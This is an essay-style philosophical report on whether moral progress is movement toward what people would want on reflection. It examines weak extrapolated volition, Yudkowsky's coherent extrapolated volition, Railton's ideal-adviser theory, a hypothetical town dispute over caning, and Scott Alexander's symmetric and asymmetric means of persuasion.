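# Moral progress as movement toward what people would want on reflection

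## The claim and what it has to show

Moral progress is change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, in the norms its members hold one another to, or in its institutions. The usual examples are the end of legal slavery, votes for women, and the disappearance of entertainments such as burning cats alive. Philosophers disagree about whether these changes are improvements in any stronger sense than being closer to what people now think, and social scientists disagree about what caused them. According to one hopeful view, pessimists are right that societies settle most moral disputes by pressure and force, with results that are close to random. But a few means of conflict favour opinions that survive better information and more thought, so over centuries the outcomes shift toward what people on both sides would want if they reflected a little more.

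### A remark in a comment thread

The view comes from a short exchange of comments under an online forum essay about how people judge one another by the company they keep. The first commenter had come to believe, with some alarm, that deliberation plays only a minor part in moral change. On this account, a small vanguard takes up a new morality, often for poor reasons and partly for the rewards of belonging to a vanguard. It is outnumbered but better coordinated than its opponents, so it can pressure them. Some become true believers, while others fall silent or profess views they don't hold. The vanguard then teaches everybody's children, and the old morality disappears as the people who held it die. The commenter credited liberal societies with gentler methods, since their members more often withhold cooperation than go to war, but thought the underlying process was the same and no more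 certain to bring improvement in the long run.

The replier accepted most of this. He or she used Scott Alexander's distinction between symmetric means of winning a conflict, which work equally well for any cause, and asymmetric means, which work better for some causes because of what those causes claim or whom they serve. Violence is the standard symmetric case. The replier thought that contests fought by symmetric means produce more or less a random walk, in which no direction is preferred, while asymmetric means pull very slightly toward "a weakly extrapolated volition of the players on both sides". This is roughly what both sides would want if they knew somewhat more and had thought somewhat longer, with the extrapolation kept short enough that they would accept the result once somebody explained it to them. Up close, only the random part would be visible, and the pull would show only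 to someone looking back over a very long period.

This claim comes from a comment a few sentences long, and nobody in the thread developed it into a theory or offered data for it. The commenter immediately added that the effect needs a long time and that the present century may not allow for it. Another comment raised a worse possibility, that new asymmetric means could favour bad ideas, and named AI-assisted persuasion and the lock-in of values (a state in which a society's values can no longer change) as the dangers. A similar idea appeared earlier in the discussion under MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Whither Moral Progress?*, where one commenter thought that moral progress had taken place and that continued pressure from people was the likely cause.

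### Change, progress and the trouble with measuring from the present

Moral change is any lasting shift in a society's moral beliefs, norms or institutions, whether good or bad. The blog post *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020) similarly defines a moral revolution, which is a larger shift, as "a change in social beliefs and practices about rights, wrongs, goods and bads". It is not a change in moral truth, if there is such a thing. Moral progress is moral change for the better by some stated standard, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the standard.

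Present opinion fails as a standard for moral progress, because anyone who measures the past only by its distance from the present will find steady improvement even if moral opinion has wandered at random. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) through a sceptical character named Subhan. The same illusion appears when a walker moves one step left or right at each of a hundred coin tosses and the final position is called "today". The typical distance from today (the root of the mean squared distance) is the square root of the number of steps still to come, which is 10 steps at the start, about 7 at the halfway point, 5 after seventy-five tosses and zero at the end. The walker seems to have been heading for today's position all along, though no toss favoured it. Yudkowsky added that a person who extended the shrinking gap into the future would have to make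 the absurd prediction that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

Defining progress as the growth of one admired value does not help much either. If progress means that people help each other more, then a world in which everybody helps everybody all the time is perfect by definition. Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared such a life to ants following one another in a circle. One can still sensibly ask whether more helping would be better, so "progress" must mean something other than "more helping". Liberty has the same problem, because people who drop a moral rule usually become freer but make progress only if the rule was a bad one.

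Yudkowsky also asked how people come to hold new ideals. Suppose moral progress consists in the spread of democracy. At some point, people who had no notion of democracy as a good thing invented it. How did they move toward an ideal they did not yet have? An adequate account of moral progress must therefore identify a direction that does not depend on where moral change happened to end up, and explain how people acquire an ideal they lack.

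### Rival standards

Philosophers have offered several standards that are meant to do better than present opinion.

The most demanding account of moral progress appeals to moral truths that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Moral beliefs then progress as beliefs in astronomy do, by getting closer to the facts. This gives progress a fixed direction, but defenders of the account must say what the moral facts are and how anyone detects them.

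Philip Kitcher's standard does not depend on such facts. He treats morality as something people developed to deal with the problems of living together, and counts a change as progress when it solves such a problem. The standard works best when everyone agrees on what the problem is. But a master and servant in conflict may disagree about whether the problem is the servant's disobedience or the master.

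Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a central place to inclusion, in which people extend moral standing or equal status to more beings. They also recognise other kinds of progress, including better moral reasoning, better compliance with valid norms and the dropping of invalid ones, and they regard the list as provisional. For Michele Moody-Adams, progress in belief comes from a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have. A society that has long condemned cruelty may come to see, without inventing a new value, that some familiar way of treating children is cruel.

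The remaining standard is endorsement on reflection. By this standard, a change is progress if the people concerned would approve of it after thinking about what to value, under improved conditions such as full information, ample time and no coercion. The forum remark implies a modest version of this standard, which requires only a little more information and thought.

These standards can lead to different judgments of the same change. Suppose a country comes to regard chimpanzees as persons and bans all medical research on them, including research that would have led to a treatment for a human disease. By the standard of inclusion, the ban is clearly a gain, because it extends moral concern to more beings. By a problem-solving standard that counts only the difficulties humans have in living with each other, the ban solves nothing and leaves the disease a worse problem than it would have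 been. By the standard of endorsement on reflection, the ban can't be judged until somebody finds out more about what chimpanzees' lives are like and how the citizens would respond to learning it. Yudkowsky, who also used chimpanzees as an example, was unsure of their moral status and so could easily imagine a wiser civilisation condemning his own for its treatment of them. That is at least some evidence that people's idea of "better" goes beyond their current opinions.

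The reflective standard has an advantage against Subhan. It defines progress by what the people in the dispute would have wanted, given their own concerns and somewhat better information, so the target doesn't depend on how history turns out. But nobody can ask a magistrate of 1650 what he would have wanted after another year's thought, and a modern scholar who tries to reconstruct the answer may well write down their own opinions, in which case progress is again being measured by present opinion. Any evidence for the view therefore has to come, as far as possible, from what people at the time believed, complained of and changed their minds about when they learned more.

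### Three theses that are easy to run together

The forum remark is compact enough to hide three separate theses.

The definitional thesis is that moral progress means approaching what people would endorse on reflection. It concerns the meaning or nature of progress, so historical evidence could not establish it. The historical thesis is that moral change has moved in that direction. The causal thesis is that conflict caused this movement, through the asymmetric means that some sides have used.

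A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. A pessimist may accept the definition but think that history has moved in no consistent direction, or has gone backwards. An economist may accept that history has moved toward what people would want on reflection but think that rising incomes caused it. Someone who believes in independent moral truths may accept the claims about the trend and its cause but deny that the trend is progress, because people could reflect carefully and still be wrong.

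Evidence for one thesis also tends to get counted as evidence for another. The abolition of a practice that nearly everyone now condemns shows, on its own, only a moral change that people today approve of, yet people often treat it as support for all three theses. To support the historical thesis, one would have to show that the participants of the time would also have come to approve of the change, with modest help. To support the causal thesis, one would have to show further that the winning side won partly by means that would have served the other side less well. This last point is hard to establish because scholars disagree about how individuals come to change their moral views. In *Moral change*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Heng (2024) sets out to replace both the dominant model of how individuals do so and the way philosophers usually think about moral history.

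For most purposes, we can leave the definitional thesis open. A reader who rejects it can still ask whether history has moved toward what people would endorse on reflection, and such movement would be interesting whether or not we call it moral progress. The historical and causal theses are the ones that evidence can count against.

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument for those two theses needs six premises:

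1. The participants in moral conflicts have weakly extrapolated wants, and these wants overlap.
2. Symmetric means of winning have no direction.
3. Some means of winning are asymmetric.
4. The net direction of the asymmetric means is toward the overlap.
5. The effect accumulates over time, and other forces do not swamp it.
6. The historical record fits this account better than it fits rival explanations.

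The first five premises together predict a slow trend. The sixth is needed because something else could cause such a trend.

**Overlap (premise 1).** The easy cases are disagreements that rest on a factual mistake. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay described a society that has always held that beings with intelligence and emotional lives like its own deserve equal treatment. After five hundred years, its members discover that a group they had excluded has such intelligence and emotional lives, and they change their conduct. Their principle has not changed, and they would have accepted the conclusion at any time if shown the facts. Similarly, a magistrate who learned that there were no witches would have lost his reason for holding witch trials.

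Other conflicts do not rest on a mistake of that kind. A husband who legally owned his wife's property might have understood her situation perfectly and still wanted to keep the property. If most moral conflicts are like this, the overlap may shrink to a few things that everyone wants anyway, such as not dying in a civil war. Societies could then move toward the overlap without achieving much worth celebrating. The premise requires an overlap large enough to favour one side in real disputes.

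**Symmetric means (premise 2).** Force has no direction in the sense that weapons work as well for a tyrant as for a republic. But wars take money and recruits, so people whose morality makes them richer, more numerous or more obedient will tend to win, whatever anyone would think of that morality on reflection. Conquest then spreads the victors' morals to the defeated, another process that a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay listed among possible causes of apparent progress.

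The premise is therefore safe only in a narrow form: the fact that people would endorse a cause on reflection does not itself make the cause more likely to win by force. Force may still favour causes with more wealth, numbers or discipline behind them. That effect could be larger than any pull from asymmetric means, and it could run in the same direction or the opposite one. Describing the violent part of history as a random walk is a simplification that favours the argument, because a steady push, unlike random noise, does not average out over time.

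**The existence and direction of asymmetric means (premises 3 and 4).** The premise that some means are asymmetric is the least demanding of the six, because a single example would establish it. Almost everything depends on their net direction. One example from the forum thread points the wrong way. The more certain people are of their moral views, the more willing they are to use social pressure and coercion to spread them. Pressure therefore favors views held with certainty over views held with doubt, and reflection often produces doubt. Public discussion is also biased, since a view that sounds admirable and feels good to believe can spread faster than one that would serve people better over a lifetime. A defender of premise 4 has to show that the helpful asymmetries outweigh these.

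The history of liberal ideas shows how awkward that weighing can be. In the late seventeenth century, Robert Filmer's case for absolute monarchy rested on the authority that God had given to Adam and that kings had inherited. John Locke answered that people are by nature free and equal, and he too argued from theology, holding that all are alike subject to their Creator and so no one has natural authority over another. A forum commenter gave Locke's argument as an example of how moral vanguards reason, but many modern readers who are glad to be rid of the divine right of kings would not accept its starting point. This is not a serious problem for the historical thesis, which requires only that the conclusion survive reflection, since people can reach a conclusion they would endorse through an argument they would not. It is a bigger problem for the causal thesis. If the winning argument was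 no better than the one it defeated, its quality does not explain why it won, and a defender must find the relevant asymmetry elsewhere, perhaps in the interests of the many people whom absolute rule had served badly.

**Accumulation (premise 5).** A small pull matters only if its gains last long enough to add up, and large changes that nobody chose can outweigh them. No one decided that settled farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states should grow and social hierarchies harden afterwards. Slavery became common during the same long transition, and these changes lasted for thousands of years. A defender can reply that the pull was weaker then because fewer people could read, travel or organise. But that limits the claim to the last few centuries, and a shorter record makes it harder to tell a real trend from luck.

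**Fit with the record (premise 6).** A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay proposed testing for direction by taking a set of moral judgements that have changed, starting as early in history as possible, and counting how often each one flipped. A random walk should produce more flips than a process with a direction, even a noisy one. The test is sound in principle but weaker than it looks, because random walks reverse less often than most people expect. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, the lead switches between heads and tails only three or four times on average, and the most likely number of switches is zero. A moral judgement that moved one way and stayed there for two centuries is therefore quite compatible with chance. A persuasive count would need many judgements that changed independently of each other, chosen by someone who did not already know which way they had gone.

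Even if moral change has a firmly established direction, its cause could be something other than reflection, most obviously rising wealth. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue written in response to the philosopher Michael Huemer, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's observation that one of the two main factors on which national values differ is closely tied to average national wealth. Richer countries have more of it, countries gain more of it as they grow richer, and unusual jumps in wealth come with unusual jumps in the factor. Hanson thought this accounted for a great many of the value changes that Huemer wanted to explain. He also noted that within a country, people who hold these values more strongly are not richer on average. Any effect of wealth therefore seems to act on whole societies, not simply through individual wealth.

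How much this weakens the claim depends on what wealth changes. It may change what people want, so that the rich and the poor value different things and neither group would be persuaded by the other's reflections. In that case the trend is a by-product of economic growth, and asymmetric means have little to do with it. Or wealth may make it easier for people to act on concerns they had all along. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested this, arguing that morality is one aim among many and that people pursue it more readily once they have food and clothing. Wealth would then be strengthening the pull of reflection. A change in circumstances could help distinguish the two readings. Another commenter, who thought technology had produced only the appearance of moral progress, predicted that a different technology could undo it, and gave the example of slavery returning if somebody perfected mind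 control. If people dropped their objections to slavery as soon as it became cheap and safe for the owners, that would be strong evidence against the idea that reflection had ever sustained the change.

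## What weakly extrapolated volition is

To tell whether reflection sustained a moral change, a historian needs some account of what the people involved would have wanted on reflection. The forum commenter, writing under the essay *Transitive Tolerance Means Intolerance*, called this wish a "weakly extrapolated volition". The term "extrapolated volition" comes mostly from a paper about what people should have a very powerful AI do, but "weakly" has no such history, so readers have to work out what it means.

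### Decisions and volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) began with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he wanted box A only for the diamond. Knowing one simple fact would have changed his choice. A friend who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has not really helped him.

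Extrapolating a volition means working out what somebody would choose if their knowledge or thinking improved in some stated way. People do this constantly without noticing. Arbital's online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that contains only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade has guessed what the friend would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

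In *Constructing volition* (2003), a year before the paper, Yudkowsky expressed the idea in terms of expected utility, the standard way of scoring choices under uncertainty. Let U(x) be how much a person values an outcome x, and P(x|a) how likely they think x is if they take action a. To a first approximation, they choose the action with the highest total of U(x)P(x|a) over all outcomes. Their volition keeps U but replaces P with F(x|a), which is how often a actually leads to x.

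Suppose a teacher gives an orderly class a value of 1 and the pain of a beating a value of −0.1. He believes that beating unruly pupils has an 80 per cent chance of producing order and detention a 50 per cent chance. Beating scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and detention scores 0.5, so he beats them. If both methods in fact work half the time, beating scores only 0.4, so his volition is to use detention, even though his values haven't changed.

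Yudkowsky was replying on a mailing list to Wei Dai, who had objected that a person's choices do not reveal which part of them comes from belief and which from value. Infinitely many pairs of U and P lead to the same choices. A second teacher might know that both methods work half the time, but think that unruly pupils deserve pain, which adds 0.2 to his score for beating. Beating then scores 0.7 and detention 0.5, just as they do for the first teacher. The two behave identically, but learning the facts would change only the first one's mind. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has to treat people as black boxes. Psychologists can study the processes that produce a choice and find out which work like beliefs and which like values, although the two will overlap and no real person has a fully consistent U. Historians can't do this with the dead, but people left reasons as well as verdicts in their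 letters, sermons and court records. Historians can sometimes use these to distinguish a magistrate who feared witches from one who simply wanted a troublesome neighbour gone.

### How far to extrapolate

The simplest correction is to supply missing facts, but Yudkowsky describes what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Thinking faster includes thinking for longer. For example, someone with an elaborate plan to reach a banana using ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.

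The condition about being more the people we wish we were covers wants that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people form their views around other people, and extrapolating each person in isolation would miss the social influences that make people kinder. Under the remaining conditions, only wishes that converge and support each other should count, and the process should follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate and interpret what they want.

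Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. Ground zero is the person's actual decision. At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible rather than annoying or outrageous. The diamond is a short-distance case. Fred's plan to kill Steve is a medium-distance case, because Fred would have to change, not just learn something.

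Yudkowsky also named two ways an extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, where several results are fairly likely. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when somebody would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Coherence" is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are neither muddled nor spread on the matter and there is no strong disagreement. Muddled opposition reduces coherence less than clear opposition does. Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them, so they are better treated as a vocabulary than as a theory.

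The forum commenter never said where "weakly" falls on this scale, so any boundary is a matter of interpretation. This report puts it at a short distance. A result counts as weakly extrapolated if the person, as they are now, would accept it after a fair explanation of ordinary length, say an evening or two of conversation rather than a course of study. The reasoning may take several small steps, but the person as they are now must be able to accept the final conclusion, because enough small steps can lead anywhere. Yudkowsky recommended much the same limit for everyday life. He thought a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, since people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

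Such a short limit is a problem for a claim about centuries. Yudkowsky remarked that much of the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, who would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An evening's conversation would not have changed their minds. Weak extrapolation from 1800 therefore does not reach 2000, and the long trend has to consist of many small steps. In each generation's disputes, the outcome shifts a little toward what those people would accept if they were slightly better informed. Their children grow up with that outcome, and their own disputes start from there. Each step could suit the people who lived through it, even though the eventual result would have appalled the first generation. On this reading, the forum claim is about the direction of each step and does not imply that our ancestors would approve of us.

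### Nearby ideas

A person's extrapolated volition can differ from the actual preferences they show in votes, purchases and answers to questions, as it did when Fred asked for box A. It can also differ from what the person later comes to want. A young teacher who hates beating pupils may stop minding after ten years of doing it, but habit would have caused that indifference, and at twenty-five he would hardly have accepted it as an improvement on his own view. Arbital gives a larger-scale example, in which predicting civilisation's opinions a thousand years from now would not reveal what is right, because by then everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains.

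Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should work out where humanity's extrapolated volitions agree and act on those shared wants. It is an instruction, so historical evidence can't confirm or refute it. It also includes a safeguard for disagreement, which human conflicts lack. If nearly everybody would want to survive but people would still differ about pizza toppings, then according to Arbital the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If humanity's wants prove too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. A school board, by contrast, has to decide about corporal punishment whether or not its members would agree on reflection, and one side usually gets its way.

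Reflective equilibrium, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is closer to what most people mean by thinking a moral question through. A person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and revises whichever seem less secure until they fit together. People can do at least part of this without learning new facts. But a magistrate who compared only his principles with his verdicts could make them agree perfectly and still believe in witches, whereas extrapolation would correct that belief. Weak extrapolation also stops long before everything fits, so a person may accept one correction that matters to a dispute and remain as inconsistent as before about the rest of life.

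### Railton's adviser

Philosophers were discussing informed wants well before anyone connected them with AI. Most of them were asking what is good for a person, and answered that it is what the person would want with full information. Loeb (1995) described such theories as enormously popular. He quoted Richard Brandt, who held that rational desires are the ones that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or roughly as much criticism and correction as facts and logic can supply. Murphy (1999) compared several versions. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the contemporary philosopher Peter Railton both assumed perfect or full information, while Brandt required only knowledge of established facts. Only Railton's version rests on second-order desires, or wants about what to want. Rosati (1995) gave these theories their usual name, "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

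In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and a counterpart, A+. A+ is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in choosing means to his ends. A+ then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

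The definition has to use what the adviser, A+, would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their needs are so different. A+ already knows everything, so he has no wish to learn, but A may badly need to. The same is true of moral rules. A headmaster who knew everything could always tell which boy had broken the window, but he would still want his ordinary self to follow rules that suit a man who often accuses the wrong boy.

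Railton thought that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the effects of different drinks. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids, but the recommendation doesn't make them good for him. This is the most useful part of the account for a historical claim, because the facts that would have changed a magistrate's mind in 1650 already existed then, and some of them left traces.

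Distance in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how hard a conclusion is to explain, so the adviser can sometimes give short-distance advice even though he is about as far from Lonnie as a mind could be. Lonnie could understand "you're dehydrated, have some water" in a few seconds. A more serious limitation is that Railton was defining a person's own good, not moral rightness. He accepted that, because of their makeup, some people's good might include things others find repulsive. A bully's informed wants could include bullying, so any moral use of the idea must also consider what the bully's victims want. Railton did this in a further part of his theory, which he also used to explain social unrest.

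### A dispute about the cane

Suppose a town has to decide whether its schools may go on caning pupils. Harold, a headmaster, wants to keep the cane for fighting, insolence and repeated disruption. Ruth, the mother of one of his pupils, wants a ban. Each has a factual reason and a moral one. Harold believes caning keeps order, and he also thinks a boy who hurts another boy deserves some pain in return. Ruth believes caning makes pupils more violent, and she also thinks no adult should hit a child. The findings in this example are hypothetical.

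**Facts.** Harold and Ruth learn that schools which replaced caning with supervised detention and extra staff had no more fights than before. In schools that banned caning and put nothing in its place, older pupils beat up younger ones for two years. A few boys received most of the canings, and they behaved neither better nor worse afterwards. Harold loses his main reason for routine caning, though he would still cane a boy for a serious assault because he thinks the boy deserves it. Ruth stops believing that caning causes violence. She also no longer wants a ban to start next Monday, because she wants the extra staff to arrive first.

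They now agree on ending caning for insolence and disruption, on paying for supervised detention, and on waiting until the staff are in place. Each could come to accept all of this in an evening, so weak extrapolation covers it. They still disagree about assaults. Extrapolation does not always favour the reformer, and the overlap is closer to Ruth's original position only because of the facts in this example. If they had learned that caning prevented many serious injuries and that nothing else did, Harold would have kept his policy, and Ruth would have had to weigh her principle against the children who would be hurt.

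**Experience.** Next, each of them spends a year in a school that canes pupils and a year in one that doesn't. Harold finds that many quiet children who have never been caned are afraid of the cane all day. Ruth meets boys who would rather be caned than lose a month of afternoons. She also meets a small boy whose attacker got only detention, which convinced him that the school did not care about him. Harold may decide that caning for assault is not worth the fear it causes. Ruth may begin to take the victim's wish for retribution seriously, though she still opposes caning as a way to satisfy it.

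They could have learned some of this from descriptions. After a few honest accounts, Harold might admit that the quiet children are afraid. But he might not care much until he had spent months among them, in which case his change of view lies at medium distance. Weak extrapolation can include only the part of the experience that a description could convey to him.

If Harold and Ruth each had a hundred years to think, Harold might conclude that nobody ever deserves to suffer. Ruth might decide that her real objection was to forcing children to do things, and that compulsory schooling was the greater wrong. (Yudkowsky included sending children to school among the present customs that people might one day regard as crimes.) They might also end up farther apart than they began. Even perfect agreement after a century would mean nothing to the Harold and Ruth of today, and neither side could use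 it to win the town's vote. Yudkowsky would give such remote selves more power to forbid than to command. He thought that if our distant selves placed an enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, that might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

After learning the facts, Harold and Ruth agree on a policy but not in their values. Harold wants routine caning to stop because it doesn't work, while Ruth wants it to stop because it is wrong. A convincing new study showing that caning works would return Harold to his old view but wouldn't change Ruth's. If they agreed in values, they would care about the same things for the same reasons, and the study would affect them alike. Agreement on a policy is enough to give one side of a dispute an advantage, but it is a weaker basis for lasting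 progress than agreement in values because it may disappear when circumstances change.

A bargain also differs from extrapolation. If Harold gives up caning for insolence only because Ruth's friends control half the school board, the result reflects their power, and we can't infer from it what he would want with better information. People can also agree on a way to settle a question while expecting different answers, like the two scientists in Arbital's example who disagree about the mass of the electron but both trust experiments. Harold and Ruth might agree to try detention in half the town's schools for two years, each confident of being right. They could agree to this without any change in what they want, and the trial would then provide some of the information that we only imagine them having when we extrapolate.

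### Objections to idealising people's wants

**The lack of a single vantage point.** An ideal adviser has to compare all the lives a person might lead, and Rosati and the philosopher David Sobel doubted that any one mind could do this. Knowing what a life is like from the inside may require the character and outlook that go with it, and the characters and outlooks of different lives can be incompatible. For example, a monk in a closed order may be content partly because he has never seriously pictured another life. An adviser who vividly remembers thirty other lives can't know that contentment as the monk does. Even if an adviser could make the comparison, he would be so unlike the monk that it is unclear why the monk should defer to him. Sobel worried that such an adviser might see any ordinary life much as we see life with severe brain damage, and advise accordingly.

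Railton noticed a version of this problem. Giving people the information needed to idealise their wants may change the wants being measured, and he thought this called for caution but not scepticism. Weak extrapolation avoids most of the difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to rank whole lives. Harold has to compare two ways of running a school, from roughly his current point of view. A little of the problem remains, because a man who was caned as a boy and swears it made him who he is can't know what he would have become without it.

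The philosopher David Enoch asked why informed wants should have more authority than the wants people already have. We trust someone with good eyesight and a reliable watch to tell us the time because these help them get it right. Someone who thinks that values depend entirely on people's attitudes can't justify favouring informed wants in this way, since on that view there is no independent fact for those wants to get right.

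For factual corrections, there is a good answer. Harold wants routine caning because he thinks it keeps order, so his own aims give him a reason to care whether it does. Railton observed that people who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually suspect that they know too little or haven't thought enough. Learning that they would still want it if they were fully informed and thinking clearly would ease that doubt, so idealisation responds to a worry they already have. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argued that attitude-based theories of the good require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most of their defenders have supposed.

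This answer becomes less convincing as extrapolation moves from correcting people's means to changing their ends. Harold's belief that wrongdoers deserve pain does not depend on the pain achieving anything else, so showing him that caning is ineffective would not address it. That is a reason to stop extrapolating early, as weak extrapolation does. Enoch's challenge also applies mainly to the definitional thesis and does not refute the historical and causal ones.

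"Full information" leaves several things open, including the order in which a person learns things, who explains them, how vividly, and which of two conflicting wants gives way. Different choices about these can lead to different idealized selves. Railton suggested that we could build up a large change in belief from a series of limited ones, about which we often have fairly definite expectations. But he admitted that this works only if the order makes no significant difference in the end, which he called a big "if".

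A person who weighs evidence by the rules of probability reaches the same final answer whatever order the evidence comes in, but the order of vivid experiences may change the answer. Suppose Harold's support for the cane in schools runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A year of disorder in a school without the cane moves him halfway to 1, and a year in a school among frightened children moves him halfway to 0. If the disorder comes first, he goes up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375, so he ends up against the cane. If the frightened children come first, he goes down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625, so he ends up for it.

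Asking which order a wiser Harold would choose doesn't help either, because each order may produce a Harold who thinks it was the right one. Yudkowsky saw that asking what definition of wisdom somebody would choose if they were wiser already assumes a definition. He tried to avoid this circularity by asking what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then repeating the question for that improved person while keeping track of the growing distance from the original. This gives the process a starting point, but he conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results.

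Weak extrapolation takes fewer steps, so there are fewer places for the paths to separate. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because giving "a fair explanation" involves many choices, and a gifted speaker might talk Harold into almost anything in an evening. Weak extrapolation therefore needs rules about where to stop and what order to follow. It should stop where the person would still disagree after hearing the case, which is different from refusing to listen. Yudkowsky imagined a version of Fred who won't even consider that the diamond might be in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. He called this Fred's volition muddled and did not treat the refusal as final.

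A cautious rule for order would count only the conclusions that a person reaches in every reasonable order, whichever side does the explaining. Any other conclusion is spread, meaning that the person has no settled extrapolated want on that question. In the town's dispute, a person could conclude in every reasonable order that routine caning should end, but might reach different conclusions about caning for assault. The rule's drawback is that each excluded conclusion reduces the overlap between opponents. People will also disagree about which orders are reasonable.

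### Overlap, and whose wants count

The argument's first premise is true only if opponents' wants overlap on something they are fighting about. Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect this, since many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, poor solutions to shared problems, or impulses that people would rather not act on. He also thought that hostile wishes, such as those of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

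Even if that argument is right about humanity as a whole, it may be wrong about a particular pair of enemies. More information can also uncover disagreement. Two headmasters who both defend caning as a way to keep order may learn that it doesn't work, and only then discover that one of them wanted wrongdoers to suffer and the other never did. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing, in his sense of wanting. How often better information leads opponents to agree is partly an empirical question, and researchers can measure it in living people.

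Someone also has to decide how to combine different people's wants. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, pointed out that theories which base moral facts on a community of ideal advisers need a method for adding up the advisers' preferences, and that specialists in collective choice had paid little attention to the problem. Yudkowsky rejected a simple majority vote. On his account, a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. In a group of 100, if each member of the majority has a preference of strength 1 and each member of the minority has one of strength 7, the totals are 60 and 70. Arbital adds that a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could therefore outweigh a majority with no great interest in hurting animals.

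But giving weight to strong wants can reward malice. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding this flaw in a bargaining method that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose 99 per cent of people would, as dictator, give everyone else a life worth 1, and the other 1 per cent would give them a life worth −100. For everyone outside that 1 per cent, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would give up almost everything to reach a deal.

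Who belongs to the group may matter even more than how to count their views. Yudkowsky would start with all living human beings and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to admit chimpanzees. He worried that a selfish 80 per cent might vote to exclude the other 20. The forum remark mentions only the "players on both sides". In the town's dispute these are Harold, Ruth and the voters, although the pupils are the ones who get caned. If the pupils count, the case against caning probably becomes stronger. A sixteen-year-old could say what he would want after hearing the evidence, but adults would have to guess for a six-year-old, who has no view about school discipline that an evening's explanation could improve.

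Counting only the players makes overlap easier to find but less impressive. Two landlords quarrelling over an estate might agree, on reflection, to stop fighting and raise their tenants' rent. Counting everyone a practice affects gives a better standard of progress but makes the causal claim harder to support, because people who cannot fight for their interests may have little influence on the outcome. Movement toward the overlap counts as progress by the reflective standard only if the overlap includes the considered wishes of the people a practice harms as well as those of the people who argue about it.

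## Whether argument favours the better-supported side

Two opponents may want much the same thing on reflection, and that shared want may favour one side of their dispute, yet the other side can still win. For the shared want to affect history, something in the dispute has to give the side it favours an advantage. Argument is the obvious candidate, because most people expect a good case to beat a bad one if both get a fair hearing, though most have also seen a bad case win.

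### Weapons that work for anybody

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced the distinction between symmetric and asymmetric means in 2017, in the Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He was answering two articles which argued that facts alone rarely persuade people, one recommending engaging documentaries and the other rhetoric and emotional appeals. Alexander objected that the other side can use these methods too. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, the films will be about equally convincing whatever the truth about smoking. Over many contests, each side should win about half the time.

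He said the same of violence, and considered the reply that better causes attract more soldiers. They may, but on this account they do so because people have already been persuaded. Antifascists outnumber fascists because people rejected fascism on its merits, not because antifascists won an earlier fight. Force therefore favours the better side only insofar as earlier persuasion has won that side more supporters, and it weakens this advantage by also rewarding the more ruthless side.

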